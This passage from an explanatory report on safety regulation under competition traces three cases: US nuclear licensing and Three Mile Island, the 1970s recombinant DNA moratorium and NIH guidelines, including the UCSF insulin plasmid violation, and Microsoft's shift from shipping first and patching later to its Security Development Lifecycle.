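In July 1971 a federal court ruled that the AEC had not properly complied with a new environmental law in licensing the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, and his colleagues decided not to appeal. In October he told industry groups that the AEC would no longer fight their political and commercial battles.

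Congress split the AEC in 1974, giving promotion to one new agency and regulation to another, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Critics had long argued that no agency should do both jobs. Nixon had also asked for a new energy agency after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, partly because he hoped to license plants faster. The split therefore had support both from people who wanted stricter regulation and from people who wanted more reactors. Congress had first considered it 18 years earlier, because of the Detroit dispute.

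### Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open in a three-month-old reactor at Three Mile Island, near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, and cooling water began to escape. The emergency cooling came on as designed, but the control room instruments did not clearly show what was happening. The operators cut the emergency flow to a trickle, and about half of the core melted.

The containment building at Three Mile Island held, and less than 20 curies of the reactor's 66 million curies of radioactive iodine escaped. Studies over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident. However, about 144,000 people left the area, many of them after officials worried publicly that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode.

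Before the Three Mile Island accident, regulators and manufacturers had spent years preparing for a large broken pipe but had paid much less attention to a small leak made worse by confused operators. According to *Seventies*, a very similar accident had happened at a sister plant 18 months earlier, while that plant's reactor was running at very low power. Bert Dunn, a safety manager at the manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, wrote a memo with advice for operators that would probably have saved the Three Mile Island reactor, but it never reached them.

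A better explanation for this failure than rivalry is that nobody had the job of collecting such reports and making sure every plant learned from them. Sending out the memo would have cost almost nothing, and the power company had a regional monopoly, so it had little reason to fear losing customers to a competitor.

The NRC then set up an office to study incidents at operating plants. It also required better training for operators, put at least two resident inspectors at each site and made companies prepare evacuation plans for everyone within ten miles. A presidential commission under John Kemeny urged the industry to set and police its own standards. In late 1979 the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams to inspect its members' plants. The companies had good reason to cooperate, because one accident could turn the public against all of them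 and, as regional monopolies, they gave up little by helping each other.

### Longer reviews and fewer incidents

The tougher licensing of the 1970s may have made plants safer. In *Splitting the Uranium Triangle*, Benson (2022) studied 115 American reactors between 1984 and 2020. For each month, he counted the reports a plant had to file about events such as unplanned shutdowns and safety equipment faults, then compared these counts with how long each reactor's operating license had taken from application to approval.

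Benson estimated that a review that took 1 percent longer was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer reported events. Reviews averaged 21 months for licenses granted before the Calvert Cliffs ruling and 82 months for applications filed after it, or 3.9 times as long. At the estimated rate, an increase of that size would be associated with about 42 percent fewer reported events.

Benson compared reactors in the same calendar year and adjusted for their age and size, the experience of their designers and builders, and the politics of their states. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 percent. He found no such link for the length of the construction permit review, possibly because companies often applied for these permits with unfinished designs, so regulators had less to examine.

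Benson does not claim that longer reviews caused the improvement. Nobody assigned reactors to long or short reviews at random, and the reviews usually overlapped with construction. The review time for the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee, for example, includes a period when construction was suspended. Most of the reported events were minor, so the study provides little evidence about the risk of a meltdown.

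Other changes after the plants opened mattered more. The typical reactor filed 97 percent fewer reports in 2020 than in 1984. Reactors transferred from regulated monopolies to companies that sold power competitively filed about 17 percent fewer. This is evidence against the idea that competition always makes safety worse, though it doesn't prove that competition made these reactors safer. Unplanned shutdowns reduce a company's sales, so running a plant reliably can improve both profit and safety.

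### Did regulation go too far?

Critics of nuclear regulation argue that it became too strict in the 1970s and priced a useful technology out of the market. Regulators issued 36 new guides on designing and building plants in 1973, and they revised 30 in 1978. Changes like these could force a company to redesign a plant it was already building. Delay also added interest costs. If a company had borrowed $1 billion at 10 percent interest, each extra year before the plant opened would cost it $100 million.

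Limits on routine radiation are another example. In 1968 most plants released less than 3 percent of the radioactive material that the AEC allowed in water and less than 1 percent of what it allowed in air. In 1971, partly to reassure the public, the AEC proposed design targets that would in effect cut the permitted levels by a factor of about 100. Most radiation experts agreed with the AEC that critics had greatly exaggerated the danger, and some objected to the new targets. Many plants were already close to the targets, so meeting them may not have cost much.

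Overly strict rules can also cause deaths if they lead companies to burn coal instead, because coal smoke is harmful even when a plant runs normally. But companies caused some of the delays themselves by starting construction before finishing their designs. A 1979 study by Linda Cohen, which Benson summarizes, found that officials in construction permit hearings rejected or set aside 89 of the 103 substantive objections that opponents raised. Cases with objections about accidents still took about 11 months longer, and Cohen concluded that the delays came mainly from the regulators' own doubts about safety.

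It is hard to say how much regulation contributed to the industry's decline. American companies stopped ordering reactors after 1978, before the accident at Three Mile Island, and high interest rates and lower forecasts of electricity demand also hurt the industry. Benson found that about five more years of review were associated with fewer minor incidents, but did not estimate the cost of the delay or the value of the safety, so the study does not show whether the longer reviews were worthwhile.

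The government has recently sided with those who want faster licensing. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to finish rewriting its rules by November 2026, to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, and to reconsider its assumption that even very small doses of radiation carry some risk. Under the order, the NRC must also weigh nuclear power's benefits to the economy and national security alongside safety. That revives part of the AEC's old double role, although promoting nuclear power is still mainly the job of the Department of Energy.

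## Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1982: rules before any accident

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop doing certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. The biologists came from competing laboratories. The agreed moratorium lasted about seven months, and federal guidelines followed in 1976. These rules came before the work had hurt anyone, whereas boilers and railroad couplers had killed hundreds or thousands of people before Congress passed effective laws.

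### How scientists joined DNA, and what they feared

The usual method relied on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries and copies alongside its main chromosome. An enzyme called EcoRI cuts DNA at a specific short sequence and leaves "sticky" ends, which pair with the ends of any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. A second enzyme seals the joint. Scientists could then put the enlarged ring into the gut bacterium *E. coli*, which copied the foreign gene every time it divided.

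In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) showed that plasmids joined in this way would multiply in bacteria. In *The Manipulation of Genes*, Cohen describes how his group then added genes from an unrelated bacterium and, with the Stanford graduate student John Morrow and others, from the toad *Xenopus*. If bacteria could copy and read an animal's genes, they might one day make human proteins such as insulin.

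They might also make something harmful. In the July letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) pointed out that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria. A strain with a tumor virus gene, a toxin gene or a new resistance to antibiotics might spread among people if it escaped from a laboratory. Nobody had seen this happen or knew how likely it was.

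### The experiment that Berg's laboratory gave up

Paul Berg, who led the group behind the letter, had already stopped one of his own projects. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumors, into *E. coli*. When she described the plan at a summer course in June 1971, her instructor Robert Pollack was alarmed and called Berg to ask him to drop it. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), Berg saw no real danger at first but suspended the work that winter. Mertz had doubts about genetic engineering in general and moved to another project.

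Their caution lost them scientific credit. By June 1972 Mertz had joined SV40 DNA to a plasmid that could in theory multiply in *E. coli*. At a meeting that August, someone asked whether she had tried this, and she answered that she had sterilized the material instead. Cohen and Boyer cloned DNA in bacteria the following March, using a method that she and Ronald Davis had published. Morrow, also Berg's student, did the toad experiment without the knowledge of Berg, who was upset when he found out.

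Berg's group lost the race to be first, like a firm that tests while its rival rushes. But Cohen and Boyer's work carried a different risk from the one Berg's group had refused to take. Their DNA did not come from a tumor virus, although its antibiotic-resistance genes raised other worries.

Scientists also disagreed about how much caution was justified. At a January 1973 meeting on tumor viruses, Francis Black of Yale warned that precautions would slow cancer research, and said that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives the research could save. Berg replied in effect that scientists had no right to play "Russian roulette" with the health of people who depended on their judgment. He later had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to SV40. All had been exposed to the virus, though none had become ill.

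### From a conference letter to Asilomar

In June 1973 Boyer announced his and Cohen's results at the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, although Cohen had wanted to wait for publication. Most of the scientists there voted to tell the National Academy of Sciences about their concern. The conference's chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, wrote a letter asking the Academy to set up a committee, and *Science* published it that September. The Academy chose Berg to lead the committee.

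Berg's committee met in April 1974 and published its own letter on July 26. Boyer and Cohen were among the signers. According to Time's *Doomsday*, the committee asked scientists to put off experiments involving animal tumor viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. It did not ask for a halt to all work with recombinant DNA. The committee also wanted an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research, to draw up guidelines.

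The meeting took place from February 24 to 27, 1975, at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for a federal bioethics commission, reports that the organizers invited 150 people, 60 of them from abroad. Sixteen were reporters, who agreed to publish nothing until the meeting was over. The scientists decided that most of the work could resume if each experiment had precautions suited to its risk. On the meeting's last day, an NIH advisory committee adopted their draft statement as interim rules for the research NIH funded.

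European scientists also helped shape the rules. Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) find in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key part in developing guidelines on both sides of the ocean.

### Two kinds of containment

NIH issued its full guidelines on June 23, 1976, requiring both physical and biological containment. Physical containment was meant to keep bacteria inside the laboratory. It ranged from P1, which was little more than careful ordinary practice, to P4, a sealed laboratory of the kind used for the most dangerous germs. Biological containment was meant to keep bacteria from surviving if they escaped. It relied on weakened strains of *E. coli* and on plasmids that were unlikely to move to other bacteria.

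The middle level of biological containment was supposed to let no more than about 1 in 100 million bacteria keep the foreign DNA alive outside the laboratory. If a laboratory also let only 1 in a million bacteria escape, the chance that any one bacterium would both get out and survive would be 1 in 100 trillion. This assumes that the safeguards fail independently and that both estimates are right.

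The guidelines required more containment for DNA from species closer to humans, partly because any virus hidden in that DNA was more likely to infect people. Experiments with unpurified rat DNA generally needed a P3 laboratory and the middle level of biological containment. Experiments with human DNA needed either a P4 laboratory or a strain that further tests had confirmed was weak. The guidelines banned some experiments, including any deliberate release of the new organisms into the environment.

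These precautions were based on estimates of a danger that nobody had been able to measure. The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, so a private company could legally ignore them. Even careful scientists might have to wait to use a new plasmid in these experiments, because the NIH director had to certify it first.

### The insulin race at San Francisco

The certification rule soon became an obstacle in the race among groups at UCSF, Harvard and elsewhere to clone an insulin gene. At UCSF, Axel Ullrich worked in the laboratory of Howard Goodman, who ran the project with William Rutter. The UCSF group preferred a new plasmid, pBR322, because it was easier to use. The table shows what happened, based on Cook-Deegan's history and the court decision reprinted in it.

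| Date in 1977 | Event |
|---|---|
| January 15–17 | NIH's advisory committee approves pBR322 but asks for more data before certification. Ullrich starts to use it soon afterward. |
| February 4 | Ullrich and others learn that NIH has not certified it. |
| March 1 | An NIH official confirms this to Goodman. |
| March 2 | Ullrich confirms that he has cloned the rat insulin gene. |
| March 19 | Ullrich destroys the bacteria. |
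| April 18 | NIH certifies another plasmid, pMB9. |
| May 9 | Rutter submits a paper to *Science* reporting the insulin work as done with pMB9. |
| May 23 | Rutter and Goodman announce the result to the press. |
| July 7 | NIH certifies pBR322. |
| September 30 | *Science* reveals the violation. |

The first mistake seems to have been innocent. Ullrich heard about the committee's decision by telephone and did not know that approval and certification were different. Cook-Deegan contrasts laboratories that competed hour by hour with an NIH committee that met four times a year.

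The university's safety committee found no satisfactory explanation for why the group went on studying the cloned bacteria after February 4. Rutter telephoned NIH's deputy director, DeWitt Stetten, and they decided against a formal report. Rutter later testified that he had wanted "to convey the fact, but not to create a need to disclose". Goodman was also talking to Eli Lilly, the main American insulin maker, and to Genentech, a company Boyer had co-founded in 1976. His notes of a March 15 call to Genentech include the words "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet."

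The group said it had destroyed the clones and repeated the work with pMB9. But it submitted its paper only three weeks after NIH certified that plasmid. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) reported that the group's speed surprised other scientists, since similar experiments at Harvard were taking much longer.

In 1995 a federal judge hearing a patent dispute between the university and Eli Lilly found that the published data had come from pBR322 after all, and that commercial interests had driven the continued use of the forbidden material. Part of the evidence was testimony from Walter Gilbert, who had led the Harvard group, that the DNA fragments in the paper began and ended at the same points as those from the earlier work. Gilbert had been a competitor, but Ullrich and one of the university's experts agreed that at least one of these matches was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

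In 1997 an appeals court reversed the judge's ruling that this conduct made the patent unenforceable, because the choice of plasmid would not have changed the patent office's decision. The court said that the group appeared to have used pBR322, and it did not conclude that the group had followed the guidelines.

This is unusually direct evidence that competition weakened respect for a safety rule, but it does not show that competition made the experiment dangerous. Tests finished in May 1977 showed that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available. Cook-Deegan judged it safer than the plasmid that NIH certified first.

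### Harvard's month at Porton Down

Gilbert's group had trouble finding a suitable laboratory. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, had halted recombinant DNA research while a citizens' committee studied it, and lifted the ban in early 1977. The group then spent about a year in a P3 laboratory at the neighboring Massachusetts Institute of Technology while Harvard built its own, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978). In July 1978 the group had bacteria making rat proinsulin, which the body converts into insulin.

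For its work on human insulin, the group went to Porton Down, the British germ warfare research center. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) explained that British rules were less strict and that the experiment could be done only there. But the laboratory had strict safeguards. In an interview published as DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, Gilbert recalled that the whole laboratory could be sterilized if an alarm went off. The group had a month there, but the experiment failed. A speck of dried rat DNA on the group's equipment had apparently contaminated the human material, so the scientists got the rat gene again.

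In August 1978, Genentech got bacteria to make human insulin from synthetic genes. Riggs (2020) describes in *Making, Cloning, and the Expression of Human Insulin Genes in Bacteria* how he and his colleagues first tested this approach on a smaller hormone, somatostatin. Because chemists had built the genes piece by piece, they knew exactly what DNA they were putting into the bacteria. Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin* notes that Harvard, which worked with genes copied from natural material, faced more legal restrictions.

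The guidelines therefore gave an advantage to a method that avoided one of the feared hazards, the accidental cloning of unknown genes. But they were not the only factor in the race. Contamination ruined Harvard's attempt in Britain, and the National Academies' *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) argues that the competing groups had different goals. Genentech needed a product, while the university groups also wanted to learn how genes work.

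### Why the moratorium held

Cook-Deegan knows of no violation of the 1974 moratorium, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls it "universally observed". That is probably close to the truth, but nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a small violation could easily have gone unnoticed. The UCSF violation stayed out of the press for almost seven months even though there were written rules, a local safety committee and an NIH official who knew about it.

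Still, several circumstances made restraint easier than it was for steamboat owners or reactor manufacturers. Few laboratories could do the work, and their members knew one another. Boyer's laboratory was a major source of the EcoRI enzyme, so scientists who ignored the request risked offending people whose help they needed. NIH paid for much of the research, so scientists who defied it could lose a grant and the goodwill of colleagues who would review their next application. NIH also helped pay for the Asilomar meeting, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*.

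The moratorium covered only a few kinds of experiment for seven months, so a laboratory that broke it would have gained only a short lead. Scientists could work on other experiments in the meantime. The researchers also had a personal reason to be careful, because an escaped germ would probably have infected them first, whereas railroad managers faced no such risk from coupling accidents.

Fear of outside regulation better explains why scientists accepted the 1976 guidelines than why they stopped work in 1974. By March 1977 Congress was considering two bills to regulate the research, and fourteen more followed over the next few years. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, could tell scientists who disliked his guidelines that a law might be worse. Cook-Deegan thinks news of the UCSF violation that spring could have led Congress to pass a law.

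The guidelines constrained even some scientists who thought them pointless. Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School called the dangers imaginary, and the press accused him of breaking the rules in 1977. Investigators found problems with his paperwork but none with his laboratory practices. In a much more serious case in 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad without the required approval. He lost several grants and resigned as head of his department.

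Commercial stakes were also lower during the 1974 moratorium, when insulin from bacteria was only a prospect. By 1977, companies were offering money and shares to the people who might produce it. The comparison suggests that scientists found it easier to agree on restraint before there was a product to sell, though the 1976 guidelines were also more complicated than the moratorium and lasted much longer. People who cite Asilomar as a model, including some who want to slow AI development, therefore need to ask whether their case has the same advantages.

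### What the Asilomar agenda left out

The Asilomar organizers concentrated on laboratory accidents. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, who served on the Cambridge citizens' committee and later wrote the history *Genetic Alchemy* (1982), was among those who called this approach too technical. Critics wanted to know who would control the technology, who would profit from it and whether scientists should alter human genes at all. They also objected that the people at the meeting were mostly biologists with a stake in the research.

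In *Molecular Politics* (1994), her history of the American and British rules, Susan Wright argued more broadly that leading scientists turned a social question into a technical problem they could solve themselves. She also argued that commercial and political interests later helped loosen the rules those scientists had written.

Good evidence supports the complaint about commerce. Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods in November 1974, during the moratorium and three months before Asilomar. Berg knew about the application. Yi writes that Stanford defended the patent partly as a way to control how safely people used the technology. He finds little sign that this worked, and cites the UCSF violation as a counterexample.

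The agenda also omitted biological weapons. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against these weapons and could have explained the threat. A defender of the agenda could answer that governments were already dealing with them through an international treaty banning biological weapons, which took effect on March 26, 1975, a month after the meeting (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). But the treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly continued a large weapons program after joining it.

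The narrow agenda probably helped the scientists reach a detailed position on containment in four days. Agreement would have been much harder if they had also needed to settle patents, weapons and human genetic engineering. The critics object that no comparable meeting on those subjects followed while the rules were still being written.

### Were the rules too strict?

Other critics thought scientists had frightened the public over nothing. Recombinant DNA caused no epidemic, and Cook-Deegan concludes that the feared hazards turned out not to be substantial. By the late 1970s scientists had shown that bacteria also exchange genes in nature, and many were convinced that the weakened laboratory strains were very unlikely to cause disease.

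NIH's first relaxed guidelines took effect in January 1979, and it relaxed them again in 1980. In 1982 its advisory committee considered making them voluntary but kept them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding and reduced the requirements further. By then scientists could do most routine experiments with the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* under simple precautions. Eli Lilly was ready to produce human insulin the same year.

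The lack of accidents in the first years is weak evidence that the rules were unnecessary, because the rules may have prevented some. The later record is stronger evidence, because researchers did far more of this work with much lighter precautions and no known outbreak resulted. But scientists in 1974 could not have known that, and a seven-month delay to a few kinds of experiment was a small sacrifice for time to find out. The years of P3 and P4 requirements were a greater burden, especially for groups like Gilbert's.

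Wright doubted that new evidence alone explained why the rules were relaxed. In an earlier article, she argued that scientists had gathered good reasons to dismiss the risk of an epidemic but had paid less attention to the danger to laboratory workers. Industry also wanted looser rules, and biologists lobbied Congress against a law. The reassuring evidence and the commercial pressure grew over the same few years, so the timing cannot show which mattered more.

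Scheffler (2025) argues in *Asilomar Goes Underground* that local regulation in and around Boston helped make the commercial biotechnology industry possible there. The area now has the world's densest concentration of such companies.

Cook-Deegan believes that an inflexible law on recombinant DNA would have been a serious mistake. The federal rules were guidelines, so NIH could revise them as evidence arrived, without waiting for Congress. This limited the harm from early precautions that turned out to be too strict.

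## Software security: selling first and fixing later

Software companies sold programs to hundreds of millions of people and found many of the security flaws afterward, whereas the biologists who met at Asilomar agreed on precautions before anyone had a product to sell. A security flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider do something the software should prevent, such as reading private files or taking over the computer. The usual remedy is a patch, an update that replaces the faulty code.

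In 2001, self-spreading programs called worms hit hundreds of thousands of computers running Microsoft's software. Early the next year, Microsoft stopped most work on Windows for about two months to look for flaws, and it later required security checks during product development. European law will not require similar work from software makers in general until December 2027.

### Why early release pays

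Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist, argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that poor incentives cause at least as much insecurity as technical problems do. He started from three features of the software market. People gain from using the same software as others, partly because developers write more programs for a popular system. The first copy of a program may cost millions to produce, but further copies cost almost nothing. Customers who have built their work around one system find it expensive to switch.

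Together these features tend to leave one company with most of the market, so entering early is very valuable. In the two-firm example, this is like a larger prize for rushing. Anderson described the habit of shipping a product on Tuesday and getting it right by version 3 as "perfectly rational behaviour" in many such markets. Strict security could also slow a new system's growth by making it harder for developers to write programs for it. He thought this explained why Windows 95 and 98 had so little protection.

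Buyers could not easily reward a more careful company, because they couldn't tell which software was secure. Anderson borrowed an example from the economics of used cars, in which half the cars are worth $3,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer about $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad ones remain and the price falls to $1,000. Similarly, a software company that spends more on security may be unable to charge for it.

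Outside evaluators could in principle solve this problem, but under the Common Criteria, the main international scheme, the vendor chose and paid the evaluator, so it had a reason to look for a lenient one. Congress had made a similar mistake in 1838, when it had steamboat owners pay their inspectors.

Software licenses also usually disclaim responsibility for damage, and *Market Failure*, a Purdue University lecture handout, lists the lack of liability among the reasons companies neglect security. Anderson's evidence that liability matters came from cash machines. American banks had to prove that a customer who disputed a withdrawal was wrong or lying, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. The American banks spent less on security but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively.

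Some of the harm falls on strangers. Anderson cited the economist Hal Varian's point that people might pay $100 to protect their own computers but not even $1 to stop someone from using those computers to attack a company's website.

### The patching model

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models a company that decides when to release a program and how much to spend on patching it. Waiting gives the company time to remove bugs but delays sales. A patch costs about the same to produce for a thousand customers as for ten million. A company that is better at patching can therefore release earlier.

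Suppose that fixing a flaw before release would delay a program by a month and lose $1 million in sales, while patching it later would cost $200,000. If customers don't pay less for the flawed version, the company saves $800,000 by releasing first, however many copies it sells. A carmaker's recall costs, by contrast, grow with the number of cars recalled. At $50 per car, recalling 1,000 cars would cost $50,000 and recalling 10 million would cost $500 million, so a carmaker with a larger market has more reason to fix a fault before selling.

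In the 2006 version of the model in *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist releases its program later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is presumably because the monopolist ignores the part of the benefit of an earlier release that customers keep. The 2003 version also covers two competing companies. The one whose product customers value more always releases earlier than a monopolist would, with more bugs, and spends more on patching.

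A company that sells a program with flaws is not always investing too little in security, but the best release date is later if the flaws also harm people who never bought the program.

Patching also works less well against attackers than against ordinary faults. Anderson imagined a program with 1 million flaws, each of which would take an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, which is only 1 percent of the total, so the defender has probably missed the attacker's flaw. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 and 10 percent, which seems to be an arithmetic slip, and the corrected numbers make his point stronger.) The defender does better if many flaws have the same cause and one change can remove them all.

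Security specialists had known since at least the early 1970s that finding and patching flaws one at a time was a poor way to make a system secure, so ignorance of the general problem can't explain why companies still relied on that approach thirty years later.

### Microsoft's rivals and the worms of 2001

By the mid-1990s Microsoft dominated the market for personal computer operating systems, but Netscape had the leading web browser. In May 1995 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chief executive, told his senior staff that the internet was the company's top priority. Microsoft released Internet Explorer that August and a third version a year later, and gave the browser away. It was also competing with makers of Unix systems, and later with the free system Linux, to sell businesses the software that runs websites and office networks. Windows 2000 Server came with Microsoft's web server software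 already switched on, which made setup easier but exposed even owners who did not need a web server to attack.

In July 2001 the Code Red worm spread through a flaw in Microsoft's web server. Infosecurity Magazine's *Worms and Wildly Insecure Software* cites a news report that the worm infected more than 300,000 computers in two weeks, including some at the Departments of Defense and Justice. Microsoft had released a patch about a month earlier, but many owners had not installed it. After another worm, Nimda, followed in September, the research firm Gartner advised businesses hit by both to look for alternatives to Microsoft's web server.

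In *A Look at Windows .NET Server Security*, Thurrott (2002) traces Microsoft's change of course to a different event, a senior executive's reaction to an embarrassing Windows flaw found in late 2001. In January 2002, Gates wrote to all of the roughly 50,000 employees that security should come before new features. He warned that customers who didn't trust Microsoft's software would not use its other products.

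The race with Netscape may have made Microsoft less careful, but there is little direct evidence that it did. Windows security was also weak on personal computers, where Microsoft had few serious competitors. Customers couldn't easily leave and licenses limited Microsoft's liability, which is enough to explain the weak security there. The evidence that competition encouraged the reform is better, since Gartner was telling server customers to consider switching.

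### The halt in Windows development

Directions on Microsoft (2002) reported that the Windows division would stop writing new code for the month of February 2002. *Gates says Microsoft security push cost $100 mln* (Abreu, 2002) quotes Gates as saying that the company had planned for 30 days and needed nearly twice that. Thurrott gives 10 to 12 weeks, possibly because some teams returned to normal work later than others.

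In February 2002, Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development to focus on security, and more than 8,500 engineers took part. According to Neowin's *Microsoft briefly stopped Windows development in February 2002 to focus on security*, their training filled a 950-seat hall twice a day for five days. They then searched the existing Windows code for flaws. In March, according to an eWeek timeline, Microsoft postponed the release of its next server system, which went on sale in April 2003.

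Gates put the cost at more than $100 million, and Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, reports that most of it came from the halt in writing code. That is about $12,000 per engineer, or roughly a third of 1 percent of Microsoft's $28 billion revenue that year. A later promotional article, Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"*, gives a figure of more than $200 million for training over 13,000 Windows employees, which probably covers a longer period. Microsoft's market share made such a pause possible, but a small company competing for its first customers might have lost them to a rival.

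In 2004 Microsoft's leaders approved a permanent process, the Security Development Lifecycle. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe how it works:

- During design, each team lists what an attacker might want from its part of the program and how an attacker could reach it. The team then plans defenses.
- Features that most customers don't need stay switched off unless someone turns them on, so a flaw in one of them exposes fewer people.
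- While writing the code, engineers use automated tools to look for common mistakes and feed the program malformed data to see whether it fails.
- When the program is nearly complete, the team stops for another round of code review and testing, modeled on the halt of 2002.
- Two to six months before the program is finished, a central security team that did not build it reviews whether it is ready for customers.

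Starting security work during design avoids part of the Collingridge dilemma, because a plan is easier to change than a finished program. People outside the product team also made the judgment in the final review, whereas the service that would use a nuclear weapon chaired that weapon's review.

### What happened to the number of flaws

Microsoft publishes a security bulletin when it fixes one or more flaws. In 2004 a Microsoft engineer gave these comparisons for the first products to go through the new checks. The Windows figures include only bulletins the company rated "critical" or "important".

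| Product | Periods compared | Bulletins before | Bulletins after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows 2000 Server and Windows Server 2003 | First 320 days on the market | 40 | 9 |
| SQL Server 2000 | 15 months before and after a major update | 13 | 3 |
| Exchange 2000 | 21 months before and after a major update | 7 | 1 |

The Windows comparison is the most useful, because both products were new. It shows a fall of 78 percent, even though outsiders were probably looking harder for flaws by 2003. The other two rows compare the same product at different ages, so bulletins might have become rarer anyway once people had found the easier flaws. A later count in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gives 62 bulletins for Windows 2000 and 24 for Server 2003, a fall of 61 percent.

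All of these counts come from Microsoft, which decided what to announce and how to rate it. One bulletin can also cover several flaws. The reviewers missed some serious flaws. For example, the new server system still contained the one that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003.

Customers saw much less improvement at first. Microsoft issued 100 security bulletins in 2000, 60 in 2001 and 72 in 2002, according to RCPmag's *Nearly One Year Later, Trustworthy Computing a Work in Progress* (2003). Most customers were still running older software, and MCPmag's *Viewpoint* (2003) predicted that the more secure systems would take several years to reach even half of the servers in use. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected tens of thousands of machines within minutes, although a patch had been available for months. A patch costs the seller little to copy, but each customer still has to test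 and install it.

### Did the norm last?

Microsoft kept the Security Development Lifecycle and put Vista, its next version of Windows for personal computers, through the whole process. The company said Vista was on track to have about half as many security flaws as its predecessor, despite having more code. But over the following years Microsoft moved much of its business to online services, where one failure at the company can expose many customers at once.

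In 2023 intruders linked to China got into email accounts that Microsoft hosted for 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the U.S. Commerce Secretary. They took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone. The U.S. Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and outside experts, concluded in 2024 that the intrusion was preventable. The board called Microsoft's security culture inadequate and said the company had moved away from the principle in Gates's memo.

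The board found that in 2021 Microsoft stopped replacing the digital keys that protected its consumer accounts, after the manual process for doing so contributed to a major outage. The company had not yet built an automatic process. Microsoft had put availability ahead of control, as the armed forces did when they resisted locks on nuclear weapons.

The board found that other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, even though they competed in the same market. It did not blame competition in particular. A 2024 ProPublica investigation of an earlier flaw provides more direct evidence of competitive pressure. Andrew Harris, a former Microsoft employee, said that colleagues had resisted dealing with the flaw partly because the company was pursuing government cloud contracts. This is one person's account, and Microsoft said that it had taken the issue seriously and reviewed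 it several times.

Microsoft had announced a new security program in November 2023, before the board's report. In May 2024 it expanded the program and tied part of its top executives' pay to progress on security. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told employees to choose security whenever it conflicted with another priority, much as Gates had done 22 years earlier. In June the company's president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every problem the report identified. That September the company said it had the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers working on security.

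Outsiders cannot easily tell how much has improved. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, so the board could not check the response to its criticisms. In July 2025 attackers got around a new patch for SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, and broke into hundreds of systems before the company released a more complete fix.

### When competition speeds up patching

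Once people know about a flaw, competition can encourage companies to fix it sooner. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that appeared in several companies' products. They found that how quickly a company patched a flaw depended on both the rivals and the companies in other markets that shared it.

An earlier version of the paper, *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release* (Arora, Forman and colleagues, 2005), estimated the two effects separately. Competition from rivals brought a patch forward by 52 days on average, since customers could compare how quickly each company responded. The presence of any other company with the same flaw brought it forward by about 24 days, because the first company to publish a patch also reveals the flaw in everyone else's product.

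*The effect of competition intensity on software security* (Jo, 2017) reached a different result for web browsers, based on 586 flaws patched between 2007 and 2016. Browser makers released patches about 5 days sooner when they had one fewer competitor, though a maker with a very large market share was slower. In Jo's model, companies attract users only through better security. A monopolist spends nothing on security because its users have nowhere else to go. Each company spends the most when there are two, and less as more join, because each can expect to win fewer users.

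Jo's result is less general than it looks because Internet Explorer accounted for 441 of the 586 flaws. Jo adjusted for a steady trend, but the number of competitors changed only over time, so another change in the same years could still have affected patching speed. Both studies are consistent with some competition being better than none, and Jo's suggests that the benefit may shrink or reverse as more companies enter.

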